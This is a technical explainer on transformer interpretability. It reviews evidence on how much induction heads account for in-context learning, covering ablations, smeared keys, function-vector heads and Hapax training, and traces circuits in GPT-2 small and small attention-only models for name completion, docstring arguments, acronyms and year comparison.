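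In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features there, which the later head read through its keys. This is K-composition, as in the 2021 induction circuit, but it can't be detected from the tokens alone. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They think the mechanism explains only part of what the head does with places, since many of its examples from ordinary text had no place that was the odd one out.

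## How much in-context learning induction heads account for

In-context learning is a language model's use of the text it is given, without any change to its weights. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might produce most of it in large transformers. Their hypothesis covered both heads that copy literally and heads that use the same or a similar mechanism to match and copy things that are merely alike, such as the translation head they described. The evidence was strongest for small attention-only models. Later tests on full models have had different results, partly because they measured different things.

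### Two meanings of in-context learning

One meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several solved examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model has to solve a new case. Researchers usually measure its accuracy.

The other meaning is that loss falls along a text. A model predicts late tokens better than early ones because it has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues chose this meaning because it is more general and does not depend on a choice of tasks, though they acknowledged that it does not isolate any particular ability. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens:

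$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

They subtracted in the other order, but subtracting this way makes a higher score mean more in-context learning. The score is in nats, the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$.

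Loss late in the context and few-shot accuracy can diverge. A model that repeats names well will have a lower loss late in a novel, but repeating names does not help it give the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied snapshots of 34 models saved during training. The small models had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and 200 snapshots each. A series of larger models, all with MLP layers, ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters and had 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest had a modified architecture or were trained on a different dataset.

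In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed almost constant. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning.

The predictions also changed as expected from induction. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at predicting "leys" when "The Dursleys" was repeated. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

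More than 75 percent of the final score appeared in this window, but the timing alone does not establish that induction heads account for that share. Models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would allow induction heads and other mechanisms to form together. The larger models also have few snapshots, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising.

The constant score after the change does not prove that the mechanism stayed the same. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so gaining another 0.4 nats from that better starting point is probably harder and may need additional mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered their case stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training.

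### Giving one layer the missing step

An induction head needs keys that contain the preceding token, which is why the ordinary circuit takes two layers. To test whether this requirement determines when in-context learning appears, Olsson and colleagues built models with "smeared keys". Each head $h$ mixes the key at position $j$ with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}^h_j = \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k^h_j + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k^h_{j-1}$$

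Training sets $\alpha^h$, and the function $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha^h)$ is 0, then in the text "a b c a b", the key at "c" is the one that belonged to the first "b". The final "b" can then attend to "c" without help from a previous-token head. The model doesn't mix the value vectors, so the head still copies "c".

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, smeared keys should let one-layer models acquire it and two-layer models acquire it sooner. If induction heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, one-layer models did undergo the abrupt change, and two-layer models underwent it earlier than otherwise identical models with ordinary keys.

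The one-layer result is also evidence against the idea that the change depends on composition in general, because a one-layer model has no earlier heads to build on. But smeared keys give a head information about the preceding token, which could help with more than induction. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, though larger models could also have other mechanisms.

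### Removing one head at a time

The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each of which removed one head from one snapshot of a model. For their main results, Olsson and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation with two steps:

1. Run the intact model and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force all the heads to use the saved patterns.

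This method removes what the head adds to later values and to the prediction, but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. If the removed head is a previous-token head, the induction heads still attend to the right tokens. The method therefore attributes to the induction heads an effect that depends on both kinds of head, and it does not test the connection between them.

In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the abrupt change until the end of training. Removing most other heads actually increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can predict some tokens either from the context or without it. When an ablation damages the model's ability to predict these tokens without the context, the context improves its predictions more, so the score can rise even when the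 predictions get worse overall.

Olsson and colleagues regarded the ablations as conclusive only for attention-only models. If the attention patterns are held fixed, the logits of such a model are the sum of the direct path and the heads' contributions, apart from a rescaling by layer normalization. The direct path depends only on the present token, so all in-context learning must come from the heads. Removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that contain it. The contribution of a path through two heads would be counted twice, once for each head, but Elhage and colleagues had found that such paths contributed little in their two-layer model. Olsson and colleagues also judged the loss close enough to a linear function of the logits for ablations to be a sound measure.

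In a model with MLP layers, attention heads are still the only way to get information from earlier tokens, but in-context learning can also come from heads and MLP layers working together, as with the ReLU neuron that needed input from two heads. So if removing induction heads greatly reduces in-context learning, that does not show that they supply most of it.

The small full models also gave less uniform results. In the four-layer model, the effects of individual heads stood out much less than in other models. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues could not explain either result.

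Later experiments suggest that MLP layers are heavily involved. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) compared induction heads with "repetition neurons" in the last layers. On pattern-recognition tasks, silencing either group lowered performance by a similar amount, and removing more than three of the induction heads effectively disabled pattern recognition. If silencing either group alone can cause most of the loss in performance, the two losses would add up to more than the total, so the groups probably work together.

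*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a similar problem in eight small open models. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the strongest induction head lowered a score for copying synthetic sequences by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP layer at the same depth lowered it by 2.16. The larger drop doesn't show that the MLP layer does more of the copying, because zeroing a whole layer can also remove a fixed vector that other heads need, as Fittschen and colleagues found for MLP0.

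### The case for extrapolating to large models

Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their larger series of models because of the cost. The number of heads grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, $N^{1/3}$, and the cost of testing each head grows with $N$, so the total grows with about $N^{4/3}$. By this rule, a full set of ablations on a 13-billion-parameter model would cost about 2,000 times as much as on one with 42 million parameters. They rated their overall evidence as follows:

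| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The argument for the last column relied on continuity. All the models except the one-layer ones formed induction heads, had the same abrupt change and reached about the same score. Olsson and colleagues asked at what size a different mechanism would take over, if one does, and why none of their measurements showed it.

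"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes one alternative as especially plausible. Larger models have more heads, so they have room for more kinds of Q- and K-composition. If the heads that do this composition all form in the same window of training, the curves would look the same, but induction heads might account for less than half of the in-context learning. The smeared-key experiment cannot rule this out for large models, because it covered only one- and two-layer models.

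The similar score is also not strong evidence of a shared mechanism. A 13-billion-parameter model and a two-layer model improved by roughly the same amount between the 50th and 500th tokens, but most of the larger model's advantage arose within the first ten tokens, which the score leaves out. Olsson and colleagues also found similar scores across models when they tried other positions, and they could not fully explain why.

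### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested few-shot learning in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent with averages. One percent is about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

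Some tasks used made-up labels so that the models had to learn them from the examples. In one, four letters were labeled "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". If the test item was "mango shark", the examples never included "mango monkey", so literal matching on the first word would not help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten examples; guessing would score about 50%.

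| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

Removing 1 percent of heads caused the largest drop in the first row, about 32 percentage points. Removing 3 percent caused drops of up to almost 40 points in other settings and tasks. Removing heads at random usually caused much smaller drops, although Llama-3-8B still lost nearly 12 points on the alternating letters.

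Crosbie and Shutova also tested whether the heads' attention to particular tokens contributed to in-context learning. They left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. For example, the colon before a missing answer could no longer attend to earlier labels, which had followed earlier colons. Blocking this attention in the top 3 percent of heads reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on alternating letters to 58.7 percent. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell to 61.2 percent, compared with 72.5 percent when the heads were removed entirely.

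For ordinary language tasks, researchers measured how much adding ten examples to the prompt improved performance. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1 percent of induction heads from Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. On a sentiment task, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113 percent, so the model did worse with examples than without them. But on hate-speech detection, removing induction heads did not have a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

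These experiments are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning in full models. But in every task, the answer was one of a few labels that normally appeared in the examples, so a head could help by finding and copying the right label, much as the 2022 pattern-matching head did. The results do not show whether induction heads matter as much when the model must produce an answer that is not in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova also caution that removing one mechanism cannot show whether others contribute.

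On synthetic token sequences, induction heads can account for nearly all in-context learning. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse after the removal but stayed above chance, so it had some other way to use the context. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

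### Function-vector heads

A second kind of head, the function-vector head, may explain part of the damage from these ablations. These heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the country's capital". Adding this representation to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer teach the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from correct prompts for the same task and measure the effect on the probability of the right answer, $y$:

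$$S_{FV}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, } h \text{ replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with MLP layers, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the 2 percent of heads with the highest induction scores and the 2 percent with the highest function-vector scores. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. Still, the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

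Because of this correlation, removing induction heads may also remove heads that carry the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2 percent of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, this difference nearly disappeared in models with more than a billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still hurt accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects, so results from small models can't simply be extrapolated to large ones.

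A weakness of the exclusion method is that removing the induction heads leaves in place any head that does both jobs, even if induction is essential to its work. The function-vector heads removed in the opposite test may also be fairly good at induction, since they only had to fall outside the top 2 percent of induction scores. The experiment shows that models can do without many specialised induction heads, but not that few-shot learning involves no induction.

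It also leaves part of the 2022 hypothesis untested, because an induction score measures only literal matching and could miss heads that work with meanings, such as Feucht and colleagues' concept heads.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the few-shot result, though the gap between the two effects narrowed as models grew. They therefore think their conclusions differ from earlier ones mainly because of the choice of measure.

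In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, however, ablating either kind of head affected this difference little more than ablating random heads did. That seems at odds with the 2022 ablations of small models, in which Olsson and colleagues zeroed one head at a time with attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt instead replaced the outputs of many heads with their averages and left the overlapping heads in place. No experiment has established which of these differences in method matters.

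*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) explains how the measures can rank the two kinds of head in opposite orders. The study repeated the ablations with exclusion in three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design. Function-vector heads again mattered more for few-shot learning, and induction heads mattered more for the in-context learning score. Kapl and colleagues then plotted the increase in loss at each position after removing 9 percent of the heads. Beyond the first few tokens, the increase from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing.

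The score subtracts the loss at one token position from the loss at another, so it doesn't change when removing heads raises both losses equally. Suppose that removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both the 50th and 500th tokens, while removing another raises it by 0.05 and 0.25. The first group matters more at both positions, but removing it leaves the score unchanged, while removing the second lowers the score by 0.2. In the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, function-vector heads remained more important than induction heads for predicting late tokens, even though removing induction heads lowered the score more. A large effect on the score therefore doesn't show that induction heads account for most of the model's use of context.

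The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads also depended on how the researchers had built the model. One of the three models started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers during training. Another applied one block of layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, and in both, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads late in the text. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads came from two heads in the original four layers. All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the training data alone does not determine how much in-context learning induction heads account for.

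### Function-vector heads form later

Training histories may help reconcile the 2022 results with later ones. Yin and Steinhardt examined seven Pythia models at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve around when induction heads appeared, then kept rising gradually.

A Pythia training step covers about 2 million tokens, so function-vector heads appeared after roughly 32 billion tokens. The small models that Olsson and colleagues ablated were trained on only about 10 billion. If those models followed a similar timetable, they had not yet developed function-vector heads when they were ablated. The comparison is rough because the architectures and data differed, but it supports the 2022 warning that mechanisms might change after the abrupt rise in the score.

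Many heads that became function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more effective function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may still perform induction along with something else, and their induction scores may fall because they now attend to more kinds of token. They consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads that were outside the top group for induction still did considerable damage. Their observations of training could not establish whether induction has to come first.

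### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, tested this by changing what a model learns from. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 40 billion tokens. For one of them, they left a token out of the loss whenever it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the same text:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

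The tokens in $\mathcal{M}$ stayed in the model's input, but the training loss excluded predictions of them. In "a b c a b c", for instance, the loss excluded the second "b" and the second "c" but included the second "a", because the pair "c a" was new. The rule excluded 31.7 percent of the training tokens. The researchers called the method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

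At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. The two models showed a statistically significant difference on 24 of 28 few-shot tasks whose answer was in the prompt, and the Hapax model was worse on 23 of those.

The results were different for "abstractive" tasks, which require a new answer. Of the 21 tasks with a significant difference, the Hapax model did better on 13. The table gives some of the accuracies, in percent, after five examples.

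| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Singular to plural | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| News topic | 34.5 | 7.4 |

Sentiment and news-topic tasks have only a few possible labels, so the right answer often appears among the examples and a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples whose answers differed from the right one, the Hapax model did better on 24 of 25 tasks. The ordinary model's advantage on such tasks therefore seems to have come partly from copying labels. This may also explain why Crosbie and Shutova found such large effects on tasks with few labels.

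The Hapax model's in-context learning score fell sharply and became negative, meaning its loss was higher at the 500th token than at the 50th. But when the team counted only tokens that literal induction could not predict, the Hapax model scored slightly higher than the ordinary model. On those tokens, the benefit from context grew gradually during training. These results are strong evidence that the rise observed in 2022 mainly reflected the ability to copy repeated sequences.

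Some prefix-matching heads still formed. The ten strongest had an average score of 40 percent, compared with 61 percent in the ordinary model, and one was close to 100 percent. Six of the ten lowered the probability of the token that literal copying would predict. A separate experiment suggests why such heads form anyway. When Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of a trained layer containing previous-token heads into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score among its random heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Previous-token heads are useful for other tasks, such as joining the pieces of a word, and once they exist, later heads can begin to match prefixes without a reward for copying.

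The experiment shows that a large loss of literal copying need not harm abstractive tasks. These tasks may still need some induction, because the experiment weakened induction without eliminating it. The training runs also lasted only 20,000 steps, slightly past the point at which function-vector heads appeared in the Pythia models, whose training settings Şahin and colleagues used.

The masking rule removed only exact repetitions, so it left room for looser kinds of induction. A second version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, which raised the excluded share to 52.5 percent. Accuracy at repeating random tokens fell by 89 percent, and the model did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of 24 abstractive tasks, though it did better on all but one of the translation tasks. The greater losses could mean that abstractive learning depends on approximate matching, but the model also had far fewer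 tokens to learn from. Şahin and colleagues point out that words in different languages usually fell below the similarity threshold, so the rule still rewarded the model for matching a word with its translation.

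## Tasks solved with and without MLP layers

Induction is often only one step in a prediction. Researchers have also traced whole tasks from prompt to answer, which shows more clearly what attention heads do by themselves and what depends on MLP layers. The best-studied task is name completion, formally called indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

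### Seven kinds of head in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them, and the average difference was 3.56. One simple way to pick the right name is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

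| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that "John" came before |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and signal that "John" is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and send the same signal |
| Inhibition | 4 | Final "to" | Read the signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
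| Name-mover | 3 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Final "to" | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Final "to" | Mostly take over if the name-movers fail |

The team worked backwards from the output using path patching. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the routes to a chosen later component. The other heads kept their original outputs. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell, the connection mattered.

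A further test used sentences that should cause errors in a model that relies on detecting repeated names. When the researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John instead, the model chose the wrong name 0.4 percent of the time.

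### Induction heads that do not predict the next token

At the second "John", an ordinary induction head would attend to "went" and raise its logit. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer and head, counting from zero) do attend to "went", and on repeated random tokens they match prefixes and copy like other induction heads. In this task, however, the useful part of their output is the position of the first "John", which the inhibition heads use.

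Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from other sentences. When those sentences had the names in different positions, the replacement did at least 88 percent as much damage as the same change to the inhibition heads. When they had other names in the same positions, it did less than 8 percent as much.

The inhibition heads pass on the repeated name as well as its position. To compare the two signals, the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with ones in which either signal was correct or reversed, or in which the name was unrelated. The lead of the right name, in logits, was roughly

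$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

where $p$ is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for a correct, unrelated or reversed name. Position therefore has more than twice the effect. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16, and the model prefers "John".

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys (K-composition), induction heads supply the inhibition heads' values (V-composition), and inhibition heads change the name-movers' queries (Q-composition). V-composition contributed little in the 2021 two-layer model, but it carries an essential signal in this circuit.

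Path patching also gives better evidence for the two-head induction circuit than removing heads does. When Wang and colleagues changed only what reached the induction heads' keys at "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the largest effects, and both attend mainly to the previous token. They found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, so the pointer mechanism that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2 does not seem to matter much for this task. But the patched routes could pass through MLP layers, so the experiment does not establish that the keys receive the previous token's identity directly. Wang and colleagues also did not analyze the induction heads' weights the way Elhage and colleagues did in 2021.

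### What happened without the MLP layers

The model kept 87 percent of its preference for the right name when every head outside the circuit was replaced by its average output. That is high for an explanation that includes only heads, but all the MLP layers were still running.

The full model evidently also had ways to do the task that the circuit lacked. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from both and compared the results. For some sets of heads, chosen to make the mismatch as large as possible, the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the original preference.

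In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the outputs of MLP layers with averages. Replacing the output of MLP0 made the model prefer the wrong name, as described earlier. Replacing any one of the other eleven layers had little effect, but replacing all eleven at once changed the right name's lead from 3.56 to −1.1. A researcher who tested these later layers only one at a time would have concluded that the task did not need them.

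The contribution of these layers is unclear. They may be interchangeable, so that losing one does not matter, or each may slightly change the vectors that the heads take as input. Replacing eleven layers at once also puts the residual stream in a state that did not occur in training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to names.

### Two heads and no MLP layers

Adhikari trained very small attention-only models on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start token, two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker. The model must then give the name that occurred once. For example, the correct answer is "John" for "John Mary Mary" and "Mary" for "John Mary John". Six names give 60 possible sequences.

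A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. With two heads in that layer and no more parameters, the model was always right.

A simplified solution shows why two heads are enough. One head attends equally to the first two names and adds 1 to the logit of each. The other attends to the third name and subtracts 1 from its logit. After "John Mary Mary", the net change is 1 for "John" and 0 for "Mary". Neither head needs to detect repetition, because the third name is always the repeated one. A single head of this kind fails because its OV circuit treats a name the same way wherever it occurs, so it can't raise the logits of names at the start and lower them at the end.

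The trained model roughly followed this plan. One head attended to the first two names and copied them. The other head attended to the third name and also, on average, to whichever of the first two was not repeated. Its output pointed mainly towards the right name and away from the wrong one, so the head was not purely subtractive.

Adhikari takes this as a sign that the head computes which name to attend to, but a head in a one-layer model cannot do this. The ratio between its attention to the first name and its attention to the second depends only on those names and their positions, so it is the same whichever of them comes third. The averages can still differ because softmax attention weights must sum to 1. If the repeated name has a high attention score, its second copy also receives a lot of attention, which leaves less for the first copy.

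This solution depends heavily on position, since a model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70 percent accuracy. The perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would handle new cases, because every training batch contained all 60 sequences, leaving none for testing.

Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer on this task alone. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100 percent, compared with 93 percent for the values and 27 percent for the keys. The second head therefore relies on the first mainly through Q- and V-composition, which also link the inhibition heads in GPT-2 small to the heads around them.

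### Why the two circuits differ

The absence of MLP layers is only one of many differences between the two models.

| | GPT-2 small | Adhikari's one-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | 12 | None |
| Attention heads | 144 | 2 |
| Entries in the residual stream | 768 | 8 |
| Training data | Ordinary text | 60 symbolic sequences |
| Positions of the names | Vary | Fixed |

Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complicated than a task requires because the models learn many tasks at once. This is plausible because GPT-2 small needs induction heads for other text and can also use their output to detect that a name has been repeated. But training data, scale, MLP layers and task format all differed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

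Separating them would require models that differ in only one respect. Adding an MLP layer to the symbolic model would test whether it still uses the two-head solution. Training an attention-only model of GPT-2 small's size on the same ordinary text would show whether the seven classes of head appear without MLP layers.

### Function arguments in a four-layer model

One attention-only model trained on ordinary text and Python code does have a circuit for a realistic task. Python programmers often describe a function's arguments in a block of text called a docstring, in the order in which the definition lists them. Suppose a definition lists "load, size, files, last". If the docstring has described "load" and "size", each after the marker ":param", then the next ":param" should be followed by "files". A four-layer attention-only model got this right about 75 percent of the time, and in 2023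 two researchers traced how:

1. In the definition, two heads in successive layers carry "size" forward, first to the comma after it and then to "files". The position of "files" now records that "size" came before.
2. In the docstring, an induction head attends from the latest ":param" to "size", which followed the previous ":param", and copies "size" to the current position.
3. Two heads in the last layer match the "size" in their query with the "size" recorded at "files". They attend there and copy "files".

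The last step uses the same matching as the 2021 induction circuit, except that the query contains a token supplied by another induction head, where the 2021 circuit would use the current token. One head in the second layer both carries "size" to the comma in the definition and acts as the induction head in the docstring.

The researchers tested the circuit on harder prompts, adding arguments to the definition so that the model could not succeed by counting lines or ruling out arguments already described. The full model was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent by chance. Eight heads alone reached 42 percent and eleven reached 58 percent, so the simplest account of the circuit was incomplete, as it was for the two-layer induction circuit.

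One first-layer head did little except transform the embedding of the current token, as three heads did in the two-layer model. Forcing it to attend only to that token hardly changed the result.

This task also allows a rare comparison between models that differ mainly in their MLP layers. A three-layer attention-only model could not do the task, but a three-layer model with MLP layers could. MLP layers can therefore make up for a missing attention layer in some way. But they also add parameters, and one of the researchers guessed that a wider three-layer attention-only model would have succeeded too. The comparison measured only performance, so it does not show whether the model with MLP layers used the same circuit.

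### Acronyms in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave GPT-2 small a three-word name followed by an opening bracket, after which the model should write the initials. They used 800 unlikely names, such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", so that the model could not have memorised the acronyms.

The circuit has eight heads. Four "letter movers" attend to the capital letter of the word whose initial comes next and copy it. The others mostly pass along information about the previous word, which helps the letter movers find the right letter. Replacing the output of every other head in the model with its average left performance unchanged or slightly better.

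Five of the eight heads also belong to the circuit for names. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads in both circuits. Head 9.9 moves names in one task and letters in the other, which suggests that it copies whatever earlier heads direct it to.

Part of this account can be read from the weights. The tokenizer has separate tokens for a "C" that follows a space, as at the start of a word, and a "C" inside an acronym. García-Carrasco and colleagues computed the letter movers' OV tables from raw embeddings and found that the tables map the first kind of token to the second. The pattern was faint in head 8.11, the most important of the four letter movers, but clear in the sum of the four tables.

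To predict the first initial, the model has to identify which word comes first. Swapping the position embeddings of the first and third capital letters hardly changed where head 8.11 attended. Swapping how much certain earlier heads attended from those letters to the start token made head 8.11 favour the third word. Tokens later in the text tend to attend less to the start token because their attention is spread over more tokens, so the amount of this attention indicates a token's position. The docstring model uses the same cue to find the latest ":param".

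García-Carrasco and colleagues also patched the MLP layers and found them not relevant to the acronym task, as they expected, because the task mostly requires moving information between positions. But they left the MLP layers running when they tested the eight-head circuit, and they do not report removing several MLP layers together, the test that changed the findings for names.

Their choice of words may also have left less work for the MLP layers. Every word consisted of two tokens, the first of which was just the capital letter, as in "C" and "ane" for "Cane", so the heads had a separate letter to copy. A common word such as "Chief" is usually a single token, so some part of the model must supply its first letter. This dataset cannot show whether heads or MLP layers do that.

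### Comparing years in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that depends mainly on MLP layers. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the next token should be a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small scored 81.7 percent.

The circuit has seven attention heads and the last four MLP layers, numbered 8 to 11. At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to "32" and write it into the residual stream. Three of the heads, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.9, are known induction heads. The prompt suits induction because "17" occurs twice and "32" follows the first one.

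If the heads' outputs went straight to the prediction, the model would favour "32" itself, which is not a valid answer. From the heads alone, one would conclude that the model repeats the start year. The valid years appear in the outputs of the MLP layers. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and layer 11 mainly raises those of the next 50 years or so.

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to separate each layer's direct effect on the logits from its effect through later MLP layers. They replaced the layer's output along each path with its output for a sentence whose start year ended in 01.

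| MLP layer | Drop in performance, direct route (%) | Drop in performance, through later MLP layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 39 |
| 9 | 28 | 32 |
| 10 | 56 | 16 |

Layer 8 mostly prepares information for later layers, while layer 10 mostly produces the answer. When only the paths in the circuit received the real start year, the score was still 72.7 percent, compared with 81.7 percent originally.

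Within layer 10, no single neuron can make the comparison. If $s$ is the start year and $y$ a possible end year, neuron $n$ contributes

$$a_n(s)\, w_n(y)$$

to the logit of $y$, apart from the final normalization. The start year changes only the activation $a_n(s)$, which scales a fixed pattern $w_n(y)$. A neuron therefore can't put the cutoff after 32 in one sentence and after 60 in another. Adding the contributions of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more makes it sharper.

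The circuit also handled prices and the start and end dates of events, so it is not a memorised response to one sentence. But it is not a general understanding of order either. When a sentence gave the end year first and asked for the start year, the model used the same circuit and still predicted a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", the model always predicted "32", which copying alone would produce.

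### Fewer parts in the year comparison

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) returned to this task with a transcoder in place of MLP layer 10. They ran the model on all 100 possible two-digit start years and kept only either the transcoder features or the MLP neurons whose activations varied most.

A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, while many more neurons were needed to reach the same level. Each of the main features was active for start years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years that followed. This suggests that the layer uses a simple approximate method: it detects roughly when the period began and promotes later years.

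The features also made part of the path readable from the weights. MLP0's features for numbers reach layer 10 through head 9.1, and the strength of a connection is

$$w_q^\top W_{OV}^{9.1}\, d_p$$

where $d_p$ is the direction in which MLP0's feature $p$ writes and $w_q$ is the direction that layer 10's feature $q$ reads. The strongest connections to the main features of layer 10 came from MLP0 features that respond to two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers.

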